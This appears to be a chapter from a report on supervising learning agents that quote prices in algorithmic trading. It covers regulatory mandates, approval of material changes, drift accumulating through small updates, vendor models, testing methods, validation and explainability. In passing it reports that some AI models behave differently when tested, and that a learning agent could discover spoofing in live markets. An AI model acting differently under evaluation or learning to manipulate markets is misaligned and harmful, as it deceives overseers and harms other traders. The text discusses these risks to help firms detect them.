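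The most important entry is probably the one that reserves γ, since an agent that could choose its own γ could alter the firm's business without changing the code.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the firm would record the reward, the list of permitted actions and the training data instead of the formula. People should set the reward's penalty on inventory, just as they set γ. The firm also has to state whether the agent may keep learning while it trades.

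These entries do not block anything by themselves, as Knight Capital's unconnected position limit showed. Somebody should be able to identify the setting that enforces each range in the mandate.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review gives some idea of how well firms keep such records. The FCA read the most recent self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents of ten principal trading firms of different sizes. It then requested more data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

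Most of the firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many recorded what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and on which markets, and a few added its risk limits. Such an inventory already contains most of a mandate. But some firms had not always recorded who was approved to operate an algorithm. A colleague who sees the algorithm going wrong then has to find out who runs it before anyone can act.

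Most firms also clearly defined a material change, meaning one that requires new testing and approval. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Some also reviewed past changes to find any that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, which is a good practice for any firm whose agents retrain. Weaker firms had out-of-date policies, had not clearly documented the definition, or gave the board no information about new deployments.

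The knowledge and involvement of compliance staff varied just as much. At some firms they knew the technology well and questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others they knew too little to challenge the traders, or took little part in the main processes. Some firms relied on their risk function instead.

The FCA reports these results as "most", "many" and "some", so a weakness at "some firms" might mean two or five of the ten. The review doesn't discuss learning agents either. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's later reply to a freedom of information request, gives one exact figure. The FCA had required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm is meeting a requirement. By September 2025 it had made no further data requests. The findings suggest that good records are achievable, since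 several firms already keep them, but they can't show how common the failings are across the industry.

### The annual self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires each firm to examine its arrangements once a year and issue a validation report. According to ESMA, the firm must cover its trading systems, algorithms and strategies, its governance and approval framework, its business continuity arrangements, and its overall compliance with MiFID II's algorithmic trading rules. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether it complies with each relevant one, and explain why. The risk management function has primary responsibility, internal audit reviews the work if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it.

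The FCA thought these assessments had improved since its 2018 review. Some firms had external auditors check them, which often produced a list of actions to complete. But some assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. A firm that rents a learning agent from a supplier needs both parts.

American guidance is less formal. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, issued in March 2015, suggests that brokers that trade by algorithm keep a short description of each strategy, so that supervisors and compliance staff can understand what it is meant to do without starting from the code. FINRA also recommends tracking code changes, archiving old versions and having staff from several disciplines assess the risks together. The notice predates most learning agents, but the short description it suggests would work well as the opening of a mandate.

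British firms will probably assess themselves against much the same rules for a while. In its most recent overhaul, the FCA moved a broader set of organisational rules for investment firms into its own Handbook, publishing the final version on 9 October 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *The MiFID Org Reg* (2025) describes the changes as limited. Katten's *UK regulators transfer MiFID organisational regulation into domestic rulebooks* notes that the accompanying legal instruments also dealt with algorithmic trading requirements.

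The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, lists no consultation on algorithmic trading rules among the year's planned work. It does list a review of wholesale conduct rules, which could lead to changes, and work with the Treasury and the Prudential Regulation Authority on halving the burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under that regime, named executives answer personally for parts of a firm, so the work could affect who signs a mandate. A later consultation, the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), covers trade reporting, dealers that execute client orders on their own account, and outages.

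### Which changes need new approval

Checks are a year apart, so a firm depends on catching important changes as they happen. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The firm must timestamp, approve and record each one, and test the algorithm again. ESMA lists six types of change after which firms should consider retesting. The right-hand column applies them to the agent in the mandate.

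| Type of change | ESMA's examples | For the agent quoting X |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | A new formula for the spread |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, the slicing of orders, routing | Sending market orders to reduce inventory |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Quoting asset Y |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers | Raising the inventory limit from five units to ten |
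| External dependencies | New suppliers or data feeds, changes to trading systems or access | Replacing the second price feed |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | Retraining the model that estimates volatility |

Several of these changes don't alter the agent's code. An agent that quotes a busy currency pair well may lose money on a thinly traded bond. Many firms in the FCA's review recognised this and gave an established algorithm entering a new market the same scrutiny as a new one.

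Read literally, "may alter" covers almost any edit. If every edit required a full test, a firm that recalibrates daily would spend nearly all its time testing. Firms therefore need a threshold below which a change needs only a lighter check, but an agent can still make a large change through a series of small ones that each fall below it.

### How ten small updates add up

Suppose a firm requires new approval only when an update changes the average spread by more than 5 per cent. The agent retrains every week and widens its spreads by 3 per cent each time, so no update needs approval. After ten weeks the spread has grown by 34 per cent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34) without anyone approving the increase. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can accumulate in this way.

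| Update | Opening spread | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 1.69 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.74 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 3% | 34% |

Under the model's fill formula, a dealer that kept its opening quotes all session would see the number of buyers fall from about 39 to 25. The mandate's ceiling of 3.00 would not stop the widening until the twentieth update.

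The firm can catch the problem much earlier by comparing each update with the version it last approved instead of with last week's version. The second update is then 6 per cent away from this fixed baseline and needs approval.

However, each approval creates a new baseline, and the agent can widen the spread again from there. If a manager approves every second update because it is only 6 per cent wider than the last approved version, the spread still grows by 34 per cent in ten weeks. The manager should therefore also see the total change since the last full test.

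To compare a new version of the agent with the approved one, a firm must give both the same inputs. It should keep a fixed set of market situations, run both versions on all of them, and compare the quotes. If it compared live spreads from one month to the next, it would mistake a change in the market for a change in the software. For example, if volatility rises from 2 to 3, the formula's opening spread grows by 30 per cent although nobody has changed the agent.

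An average over those situations can hide large changes. An agent could widen its spreads by 20 per cent in the most difficult tenth of cases and narrow them by about 2 per cent in the rest, leaving the average unchanged. It could also double its skew without changing its spreads. The firm needs to compare spread and skew separately, at different levels of inventory and volatility, and to set a threshold for the largest single difference as well as for the average.

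### When the agent never stops learning

With weekly updates, the firm at least has a version to examine, but it has none when an agent learns from every trade. The agent in the example trades about 80 times a session when its quotes are at their opening distance, so if a senior manager had to approve every change, the firm would need about 80 approvals a day.

One solution is to freeze the live agent and let a copy learn in the background. Once a week, the firm compares the copy with the baseline and decides whether to put it into use, so every version that trades has a dated approval. But the live agent is up to a week out of date, and the copy learns only from customers' responses to the frozen agent's quotes, not to the quotes it would have made itself.

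Alternatively, the firm can approve a range of behaviour in advance. The live agent may keep learning as long as, on the fixed set of situations, its spreads stay within 5 per cent of the baseline and its skew stays between, say, 0.35 and 0.45 a unit. Software checks each update and restores the previous version if the new one falls outside these limits. It's uncertain whether a regulator would accept this as approval. ESMA's definition could cover each update, since any of them may alter behaviour. But ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change, which implies that a single one need not be material. A firm that relies on this reading should explain it in the annual self-assessment.

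Neither arrangement covers every situation an agent might face. The agent in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* bases its quotes on its last 40 observations of inventory. With 11 possible inventory levels, and moves of at most one unit between observations, there are more than a billion billion possible histories. A fixed set of test cases can include only a tiny fraction of them, so an agent's behaviour in a crash might change even if its outputs on every case the firm checks stay the same.

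A baseline also can't show whether a change is bad drift or useful adaptation. If customers have become better informed, a wider spread may be the right response, and the firm bought a learning agent to find such responses. Somebody therefore has to judge each alert, and a manager who has approved fifty in a row may not read the next one closely. The firm could discourage careless approval by asking the business owner to record why the change makes commercial sense.

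### Two Sigma

People can change a model without permission too. In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, an American investment adviser that trades with computer models. The case is relevant here because the weakness lay in who could change a model's parameters. However, the models made investment decisions for clients' funds and accounts rather than quoting bids and asks, and the SEC brought the case under the law on investment advisers rather than the market access rule.

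According to the SEC's order, some of those parameters were stored in a database that Two Sigma's modellers could overwrite. Employees had recognised vulnerabilities in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Before then, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investments it would not otherwise have made. The firm repaid US$165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money, and paid US$90 million in penalties.

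The equivalent for the agent quoting X would be a settings file that contains γ. Anyone able to edit the file could raise γ from 0.1 to 1. The code would still match the approved version, and while the agent held little inventory, its quotes would be well inside a 5 per cent collar. Yet in Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, that change roughly halved the dealer's profit.

A mandate that reserves γ for people helps only if the firm also restricts who can edit the file. The firm should require a second person to approve each edit, keep a log that the editor can't alter, and have software compare the live settings with the approved ones before each session. The comparison on fixed inputs would also reveal the change, regardless of who made it or why. None of this is technically difficult, but Two Sigma took more than four years to fix the weakness after employees recognised it, so a firm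 also needs a named owner and a deadline for each weakness that staff report.

### When a vendor supplies the agent

A firm that buys or rents its quoting agent remains responsible even if it has no access to the parameters. ESMA distinguishes several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who answers for compliance with RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| An investment firm trades with a supplier's algorithm | The firm alone |
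| The supplier is outside the EU and has no authorisation there | The EU firm alone |
| One company's algorithm generates orders and another company executes them | The executing firm, and also the first company if it is an investment firm trading by algorithm |
| A client trades through a broker's direct electronic access | The broker must ensure that the client complies; an authorised investment firm also answers for itself |

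A firm that contracts work out to a supplier still answers to the regulator if the supplier fails. ESMA expects the contract to specify who tests, monitors and keeps records, and to give the firm access to the algorithm's data and test documents. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows the supplier to commit in the contract to meeting it. The firm must also help set the pre-trade limits, so that they reflect the risk it wants to take instead of the supplier's defaults. If it has also outsourced risk management, even to another company in the same group, it needs its own designated function to take part in setting the limits.

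In the UK, individual executives may be answerable too. Charles Russell Speechlys advises senior managers responsible for trading, risk, technology and compliance to take note of the FCA's review, including those at firms that only use other companies' algorithms. The FCA found that some of those firms had a poor technical understanding of how their supplier had developed the algorithm. In a wider 2024 survey of British financial firms, cited by the FCA, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, especially where it came from a third party, and 34 per cent claimed complete understanding.

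A rented language model is the most awkward case, because an update by the AI laboratory may materially change the agent without anyone at the firm approving it. The contract should therefore require notice of updates and let the firm stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. The firm should also run its fixed set of situations every day to check that the agent is still the one it approved. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the firm has to run each situation several times and look for a shift in the pattern of quotes.

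## How well does testing predict live behaviour?

A firm tests its agent before release to find out whether it will do what the firm intends, as recorded in its mandate. Article 5 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, keeps working in a stressed market and does not contribute to disorderly trading. This is a demanding standard for a program that learns its own pricing rule. The tests range from checking the exchange connection to running a small trial with real money, and some reveal very little about the prices the agent will quote.

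### Conformance with the venue's systems

Article 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm against the systems of the trading venue, or of the broker that provides direct access to it. The firm must do this before deploying or materially updating the algorithm, and again when the venue makes a material change to its systems. The test checks two basic things: whether the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the rules that pair buyers with sellers), and whether it processes the venue's data properly.

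Suppose the agent quoting X misreads the exchange's messages and records each sale as a purchase. After it sells one unit, its records show it is long, so it lowers both quotes and sells more. A few dummy orders would expose this fault. The same test would pass an ask of 98.85, or an ask of 90.85 based on a wrong mid-price, because both are valid messages.

Most of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review complied with Article 6, and some ran many more tests than the venue demanded. Others had poorly defined procedures, which sometimes led to poor records. Some firms said that procedures differed significantly from venue to venue, so a pass at one exchange is weak evidence about the next. A pass also covers only the installation the firm tested, and at Knight Capital one of the eight servers did not have the right code.

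### Replaying past data

In a replay, the firm feeds recorded market data to the agent and checks what it would have quoted. Article 7 requires firms to run behaviour tests separately from the live environment, which a replay can do with little more than a spare computer and an archive of market data. Replays are useful for finding software crashes, quotes outside the mandate's ranges, and differences between two versions of an agent, but they are a poor way to estimate how much the agent would have earned.

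A hypothetical currency dealer's old software always asked 100.85 when the mid was 100, and its log shows 39 buyers in a session. The dealer wants to compare two new versions, one asking 100.60 and the other 101.10, but the log does not show who would have bought at either price. The crudest replay assumes that the same 39 customers buy whatever the price. The table compares this with the fill formula from the worked example, in which customers respond to the price. Profit here means earnings on sales, measured against the mid.

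| Ask | Buyers in the replay | Profit in the replay | Buyers in the model | Profit in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100.60 | 39 | 23 | 57 | 34 |
| 100.85 | 39 | 33 | 39 | 33 |
| 101.10 | 39 | 43 | 27 | 30 |

The widest quote scores best in the replay but earns the least in the model. An even wider quote would score better still. A person might notice that this is absurd, but an agent trained on this replay would raise its price to the mandate's limit.

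An exchange's public record is richer because it includes trades at other dealers' prices. If somebody bought from a rival at 100.70, an agent asking 100.60 would probably have won that sale. But the rival might then have cut its own ask to 100.55, whereas the recording continues as if the rival had made the sale. More generally, *EvoMarket* (2026) notes that replay evaluates only the course the market actually took, so it cannot compare alternatives.

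Replay assumes that the firm's orders don't affect other traders, so it misleads less when those orders are small and infrequent. *LOB-Bench* (2025) points out that the assumption fails when orders are large or frequent, and a quoting agent updates its orders constantly. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) replays the market in E-mini futures to test an algorithm that executes orders of 100 contracts. It adds the algorithm's trades to the recorded volume instead of taking them from other traders. The paper considers this a mild assumption when the algorithm accounts for 4.5 per cent of volume and a strained one at 6.9 per cent. A dealer in a thinly traded corporate bond could easily exceed both shares.

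Replay also cannot show whether manipulation would be profitable. If the agent posts a large false sell order, the recorded prices do not fall, so spoofing never succeeds in the test. An agent that keeps learning after release could discover in the live market that spoofing can be profitable.

### Simulating traders who respond

A simulator replaces a recording of the market with artificial traders who react to the agent. According to *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), market makers use simulators to stress-test their quoting before deployment, and the simulator must show them how the market responds to their own orders.

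In the earliest models, orders arrived at constant rates regardless of what was in the order book. In the queue-reactive model, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2015, the rates of new orders, cancellations and trades depend on how many orders are already waiting at each price. A large sell order from the agent therefore changes what the simulated traders do next. *Bridging the Reality Gap* reduces the state of the book to two quantities, the spread and the imbalance between buy and sell orders, because most combinations of queue sizes occur too rarely to estimate what follows them. Data is likely to be scarcest for crashes, when a risk manager most needs the simulator to be right.

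Simulators that model each trader separately can reproduce more complicated reactions, but *LOB-Bench* describes them as notoriously hard to calibrate. Two sets of artificial traders may both generate realistic prices on an ordinary day but respond quite differently to a new agent that undercuts everyone. Newer simulators learn from order book data using techniques like those that generate text. Some are both realistic and responsive, but their training data, too, contains few crashes.

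The FCA found wide differences in how firms used simulation. Some invented stress scenarios, some used periods of real stress, and some combined the two. The better firms chose turbulent periods deliberately, added new ones soon after they happened, and ran simulations frequently instead of only before a release. At other firms, the tests were too simple or covered too few market conditions, and some firms tested without a formal testing policy. Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on the vendor's simulations. Under Article 7, a firm may test in a vendor's environment but remains responsible for the result.

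Some firms tested mainly whether the algorithm worked and considered conduct risks more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance. If an agent learns to spoof, the firm may not discover it this way until other traders have lost money. A responsive simulator could help the firm detect the strategy earlier. The firm can include artificial traders who follow the imbalance of orders, then count how often the agent posts a large order on one side, trades on the other and cancels the large order. The FCA expects firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing.

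### Agents trained in one market and run in another

Researchers can study part of the gap between testing and live trading by training an agent in one simulated market and running it in another. Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, simulated a market in which the mid-price moved randomly and customers arrived at random. An adversary program learned to set the volatility and customer arrival rate, within fixed bounds, to hurt a simple benchmark market maker.

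Agent A learned to quote against the adversary, while agent B1 learned by competing with the already trained A and never faced the adversary in training. The researchers then ran each agent alone, in a market with fixed conditions and in one that the adversary controlled.

| Agent | Test market | Mean profit | Average spread | Share of customers' orders | Steps without a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
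| A | Fixed | 506 | 4.96 | 99.7% | 27 |
| A | Adversarial | 626 | 4.96 | 99.2% | 17 |
| B1 | Fixed | 437 | 4.19 | 99.5% | 27 |
| B1 | Adversarial | 539 | 4.19 | 99.0% | 17 |

The experiment shows little about how the two agents would cope with real stress. B1 coped with conditions it had never seen, and its profit relative to the variability of that profit hardly changed, but both agents earned almost a quarter more in the market that was supposed to be hostile. There were fewer steps without a trade, so the adversary probably let in more customers, which apparently helped these two agents even though it hurt the benchmark.

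Agent A earned about 16 per cent more than B1 in both markets, which suggests that training under the adversary gave it no special protection. Its spread was 18 per cent wider, which probably explains most of the difference. The simulator divides customers among the agents present according to their relative prices, so an agent on its own gets nearly all of them whatever it charges. The crude replay has the same fault. Wang and colleagues designed the market mainly to study competition, where dividing customers this way makes more sense. A firm that used the same market to test agents one at a time would approve the more expensive one because it could charge more there without losing many customers.

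The two test markets use the same rules for prices and customers, and differ only in volatility and order flow. A live market can also differ from a simulator in those rules.

Developers often respond to this problem by varying the conditions in training. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) trained an agent in a simulator with changing market conditions. Under adverse conditions the agent returned about 1.31 per cent a year, compared with 0.76 per cent for a benchmark based on the Avellaneda-Stoikov approach. Its Sortino ratio, which measures return against the risk of losses, was 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the benchmark. These gains are useful if the simulated changes resemble those in real markets.

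A more systematic method is to train the agent on a set of plausible markets and reward quotes that hold up in the bad ones. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates two choices: how far the plausible markets may differ from the firm's best estimate, and how cautiously the agent responds to the worst of them. In the paper's simulations and empirical tests, the degree of caution had a much larger effect on the agent's behaviour.

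Caution helped in liquid markets, but too much of it reduced profit in illiquid ones because the agent's quotes attracted too few trades. A firm therefore has to tune an agent's caution separately for each market. Article 5 of RTS 6 already requires firms to adapt their testing to the markets where they will deploy the algorithm, and these results give them a commercial reason to do it properly.

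### Stress at twice the recent peak

The annual stress test at twice the six-month peak in messages mostly checks capacity. Article 10 also requires a test at twice the peak trading volume. ESMA regards the message test as relatively simple. The trading test is harder because it covers the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, so ESMA looks for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope with the load.

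Article 10's test, run at twice the peak message volume of the previous six months, can reveal a monitoring screen that falls behind, as Knight's did. After six calm months, though, that volume may be lower than on an ordinary bad day. How demanding the test is also depends on the period over which the firm counts messages. If its busiest day had 5 million messages, the test might send 10 million over eight hours, or about 350 a second. A system that passes could still fail in a burst of 1 million messages in one minute, which is nearly 17,000 a second. Article 10 does not specify the interval, so a careful firm would test both daily volume and short bursts.

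Load can also change the prices an agent quotes. When data arrive late, the agent calculates its quotes from an old mid-price, and faster traders can buy from it before it updates them. If an agent uses its last 40 observations to make decisions, those observations may also cover a different length of time under load than they did in training. A firm that only measures whether its servers stay up will miss these effects. It should run the agent at twice the peak load and compare its quotes with those at normal speed.

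### Small live pilots

A pilot is the only test with real customers and real rivals. It stays small because a firm must set limits before deployment, including a cap on the number of instruments under Article 8. The FCA found that firms were conservative at this stage, releasing algorithms slowly and in phases. It found that the better firms made small pilot trades and examined them closely.

A pilot may be most useful as a test of the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts 39 buyers a session at an ask of 100.85, and the pilot attracts 20. If customers arrive independently, as they do in the model, the standard deviation is about 6, so the shortfall is roughly three standard deviations. That one session is enough to cast doubt on every profit figure the simulator produced.

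Small changes in profit take far longer to detect. In the Avellaneda-Stoikov simulation, the agent earns about 65 a session, with a standard deviation of 6.6. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent fall in profit, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a firm would need about 51 sessions with each of the old and new versions. That is about ten weeks per version, in which time an agent that retrains weekly would have been retrained about ten times.

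Pilots are also short and small. If a severely stressed day comes once a year on average, a pilot of 20 sessions has about an 8 per cent chance of including one. Rivals may ignore a newcomer that quotes one unit but respond quickly if it quotes a hundred. By raising the size in steps and comparing results with the simulator at each step, firms can at least see when the market starts to react.

### What a thousand clean sessions prove

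If a firm runs the agent through 1,000 independent stressed sessions in a simulator and sees no failure, the agent may still fail in up to about 0.3 per cent of such sessions, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean sessions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 per cent when p is above about 0.003. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a year of 250 trading sessions would have an average of 0.75 failures and a 53 per cent chance of at least one.

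These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. The test just can't rule out anything below the limit.

| Independent sessions without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result | Failures in 250 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 65 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.75 |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 0.10 |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | 0.01 |

If the firm makes its 1,000 sessions by slightly varying ten historical crashes, the sessions are not independent and may provide little more evidence than ten would. Repeated tuning also weakens the evidence. When developers adjust the agent until it passes all 1,000 scenarios, the final clean run partly reflects those adjustments, so the firm should keep some scenarios that the developers never see.

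The annual figure also depends on every live session resembling the tests. If only ten sessions a year are as stressed as the tests, the same results are consistent with up to about 0.03 failures a year in those ten, and the firm needs other tests for the remaining 240.

Computing power makes 75,000 simulated sessions feasible, but they measure the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator omits how rivals respond, running more sessions will not correct the omission. Language models add another difficulty because, according to evidence Breeden cited, some AI models behave differently when tested. A clean test record could therefore be accurate and still mislead a firm about how the model will behave in the market.

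### Independent validation

Developers choose the scenarios, build the simulator and want the agent released, so someone else should examine their work. Banks do this under model risk management. FMSB's statement of good practice applies model risk management to electronic trading algorithms and suggests that similar practices may suit AI models. At a minimum, FMSB wants validation to show that a model gives the same outputs under equivalent conditions. To show this for an agent that learns from each trade, a firm would have to save the agent's exact state at each decision, along with any random numbers it used. A firm that rents a language model may be unable to do this.

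FMSB adds that people can judge outputs afterwards even when they can't explain them. This works well for input modules. A forecast of the mid price ten seconds ahead, for example, can be checked ten seconds later. A quote is harder to judge, because nobody observes how many customers would have traded at a different price.

FMSB's February 2026 argument cited the American guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

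SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts, which apply to a quoting agent roughly as follows.

- To check conceptual soundness, a validator examines the reward, the inventory penalty and the assumptions about customers, and compares the agent's quotes with a simpler benchmark such as the Avellaneda-Stoikov formula.
- Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened, for instance the 39 predicted buyers with the 20 who came.
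- Ongoing monitoring repeats such comparisons as products, clients and markets change.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. But supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over US$30 billion in assets. It also accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

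The scope of SR 26-2 is harder to reconcile with FMSB's earlier description of the existing frameworks as technology-agnostic. SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that both are novel and changing rapidly, but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a neural network that estimates volatility but not to a language model that sets prices. A reinforcement-learning agent that quotes by itself does not fit neatly into either category. American regulators evidently did not want to assume that the old principles work for the excluded systems, though the exclusion does not show that the principles fail.

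Regulators are still developing guidance for the excluded systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July, discusses the banking agencies' planned request for information on generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence", covering uses that include market activities. The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences. Like FMSB, the OCC ranks risk by what a system may do, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks.

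In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 sets out model risk principles for banks. A principal trading firm that is not a bank mainly follows RTS 6, including its requirement for an annual validation report. If the firm has no risk management function, the UK version of RTS 6 Article 9 requires another function at the firm to write the report. At a small firm, the person who validates the agent may therefore work closely with the person who built it, so an outside reviewer could be worth the cost.

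### Agents that react to each other

Validating one agent does not show how several will behave together. Central bank researchers have started to study this, but their experiments concern investors who decide whether to buy, sell or withdraw money, not agents that quote prices. The experiments hint at what might go wrong with quoting agents but do not estimate how often it would.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment on herding, replacing its 32 finance professionals with four language models. Each participant received a private signal about an asset's value, saw the trading history and chose whether to trade. The models acted on their private signal in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models ignored it to trade on other investors' actions in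 at most 9 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals, and when they did so they tended to trade against the trend.

That is reassuring about herding, at least for the models of that time, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Two variations are less reassuring. When told how to maximise profit, the models did follow others where that was the best choice, though reluctantly. When a red signal meant the asset was probably valuable and a green one meant it probably was not, the models gave very few rational responses, even though only the colours had changed. Testing a language-model agent with one set of labels may therefore not predict how it behaves with another.

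*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues at the European Central Bank, tested two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund that allowed early withdrawal. Investors that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, coordinated well. But once the fund's investment carried a risk of default, they often withdrew even when staying would have paid better. The researchers call this a hot stove effect because a few bad losses discourage the agent from staying again, so it never learns that staying is usually profitable. Language-model investors handled default risk sensibly but became unpredictable when the best choice depended on what other investors would do.

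A quoting agent could plausibly develop the same problem as the Q-learners. If it withdraws after a rare heavy loss, it gets no trades and therefore no evidence that quoting has become profitable again. A firm can test for this by putting a crash early in a simulation and measuring how long the agent takes to return to normal quotes.

Of these experiments, the closest to quoting comes from outside the central banks. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market with an order book and instructed language models to act as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The models followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. An agent that follows instructions is easier for a supervisor to predict, but a badly worded instruction to keep quoting could become expensive. The models traded in discrete rounds because they were too slow for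 continuous trading, so the results do not apply directly to a dealer that updates its prices thousands of times a day.

The simulations that Breeden mentioned in her Sintra speech appear to belong to *Project Logos* (2026), led by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). This project too studies investors. It will compare language models with rule-based programs as managers of investment portfolios, and look for the conditions that make their decisions more alike. It was still under way at its last update in June 2026, when the BIS described its aims but no results.

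A trading firm can run a rough version of the missing experiment by placing several copies of its own agent in one simulated market. Suppose each copy stops quoting in 5 per cent of stressed intervals. Two agents that decided independently would both be absent in only 0.25 per cent of those intervals, while two that always reacted alike would both be absent in 5 per cent. For real rivals, the figure is probably somewhere in between, and closer to 5 per cent if they rent the same model.

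## Must a firm be able to explain each price?

Validation can show that an agent behaves well over thousands of simulated sessions without showing why it set an ask price of 98.85 on a particular morning. A risk manager, a regulator and the client who dealt at that price might all ask the firm to explain it, and they would probably want different answers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute of the BIS, defines explainability as how far a firm can explain a model's output to a human, but the definition doesn't specify what that human wants to know.

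### Four kinds of explanation

| Explanation | Question it answers | Who mainly needs it | What the firm has to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Do the same inputs give the same quote again? | Validators, staff investigating an incident | Logged inputs, the exact version of the agent, any random numbers it used |
| Attribution | Which inputs moved this quote, and by how much? | Traders, risk staff, developers | A copy of the agent to rerun with different inputs |
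| General description | How does the agent usually respond to volatility, inventory and order flow? | Compliance staff, senior managers, supervisors | Results from many situations, in plain words |
| Justification | Was this price appropriate for this client? | Clients, sales staff, supervisors | A pricing policy and the facts it was applied to |

To reproduce the ask of 98.85, a reviewer needs the mid, the inventory, the volatility estimate, γ, k, the time left in the session and the version of the code. The log also has to record any changes to the price after the formula ran. If a floor raised the ask to 99.50, the client saw that price, and the formula's inputs alone can't explain it.

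A firm can reproduce a quote without understanding it. If a neural network gives 98.85 twice, the second run doesn't explain the price. A general description such as "the agent lowers its quotes when it holds stock" is true and useful, but it doesn't show whether the quote of 98.85 was lowered by the right amount.

Justifying a price means giving reasons for it, which is different from attributing it to the inputs that moved it. A firm can sometimes justify a price without knowing how the model produced it, for example when the price matches a written schedule for that type of client. It can also know exactly what moved a price but be unable to defend it, for instance if the agent charges more to clients who rarely complain.

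### What Article 2 asks for

ESMA bases its case for explainability on Article 2 of RTS 6, which concerns compliance staff. The UK text, *General organisational requirements*, requires the firm to ensure that these staff have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. They must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge and, unless they have direct access to the kill switch themselves, must always be able to reach the people who do.

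That wording mentions neither individual prices nor explanation. ESMA infers from it that the systems and algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. The inference is reasonable, though limited. Article 2 assumes that somebody at the firm has detailed knowledge to pass on, and regular meetings between compliance staff and engineers achieve little if the engineers can't say how the agent behaves either.

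An engineer can know an agent's reward, inputs, training data and test results in detail and still be unable to explain a particular quote. Article 2 therefore supports requiring a general description of the agent much better than it supports requiring an attribution for every price, and it does not concern justifying prices to clients. ESMA's reading, like the rest of the briefing, is not binding.

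Other supervisors seem to share ESMA's view. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that most authorities want firms to be able to explain their AI models and would probably distrust results that nobody can understand. They also found that existing guidelines on model risk cover explainability, explicitly or by implication, but only at a very high level. The guidelines therefore don't specify precisely how much explanation is enough.

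### FMSB's objection

FMSB expects practical limits on interpreting the inner workings of complex models. It argues that as firms give models broader objectives, intermediate results may become unavailable, and it may not always be possible to trace an output back to particular inputs. It would focus on monitoring outputs and on independent controls that match the risk of those outputs. Its minimum for validation is that outputs be reproducible, which is the least informative of the four explanations.

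The position has a drawback. FMSB itself notes, in discussing possible systemic risks, that less transparent techniques could make such problems slower to detect, escalate and contain. Knight Capital's failure lasted 45 minutes, much of it because engineers did not know why their router was sending orders, even though the router ran ordinary code that they could read.

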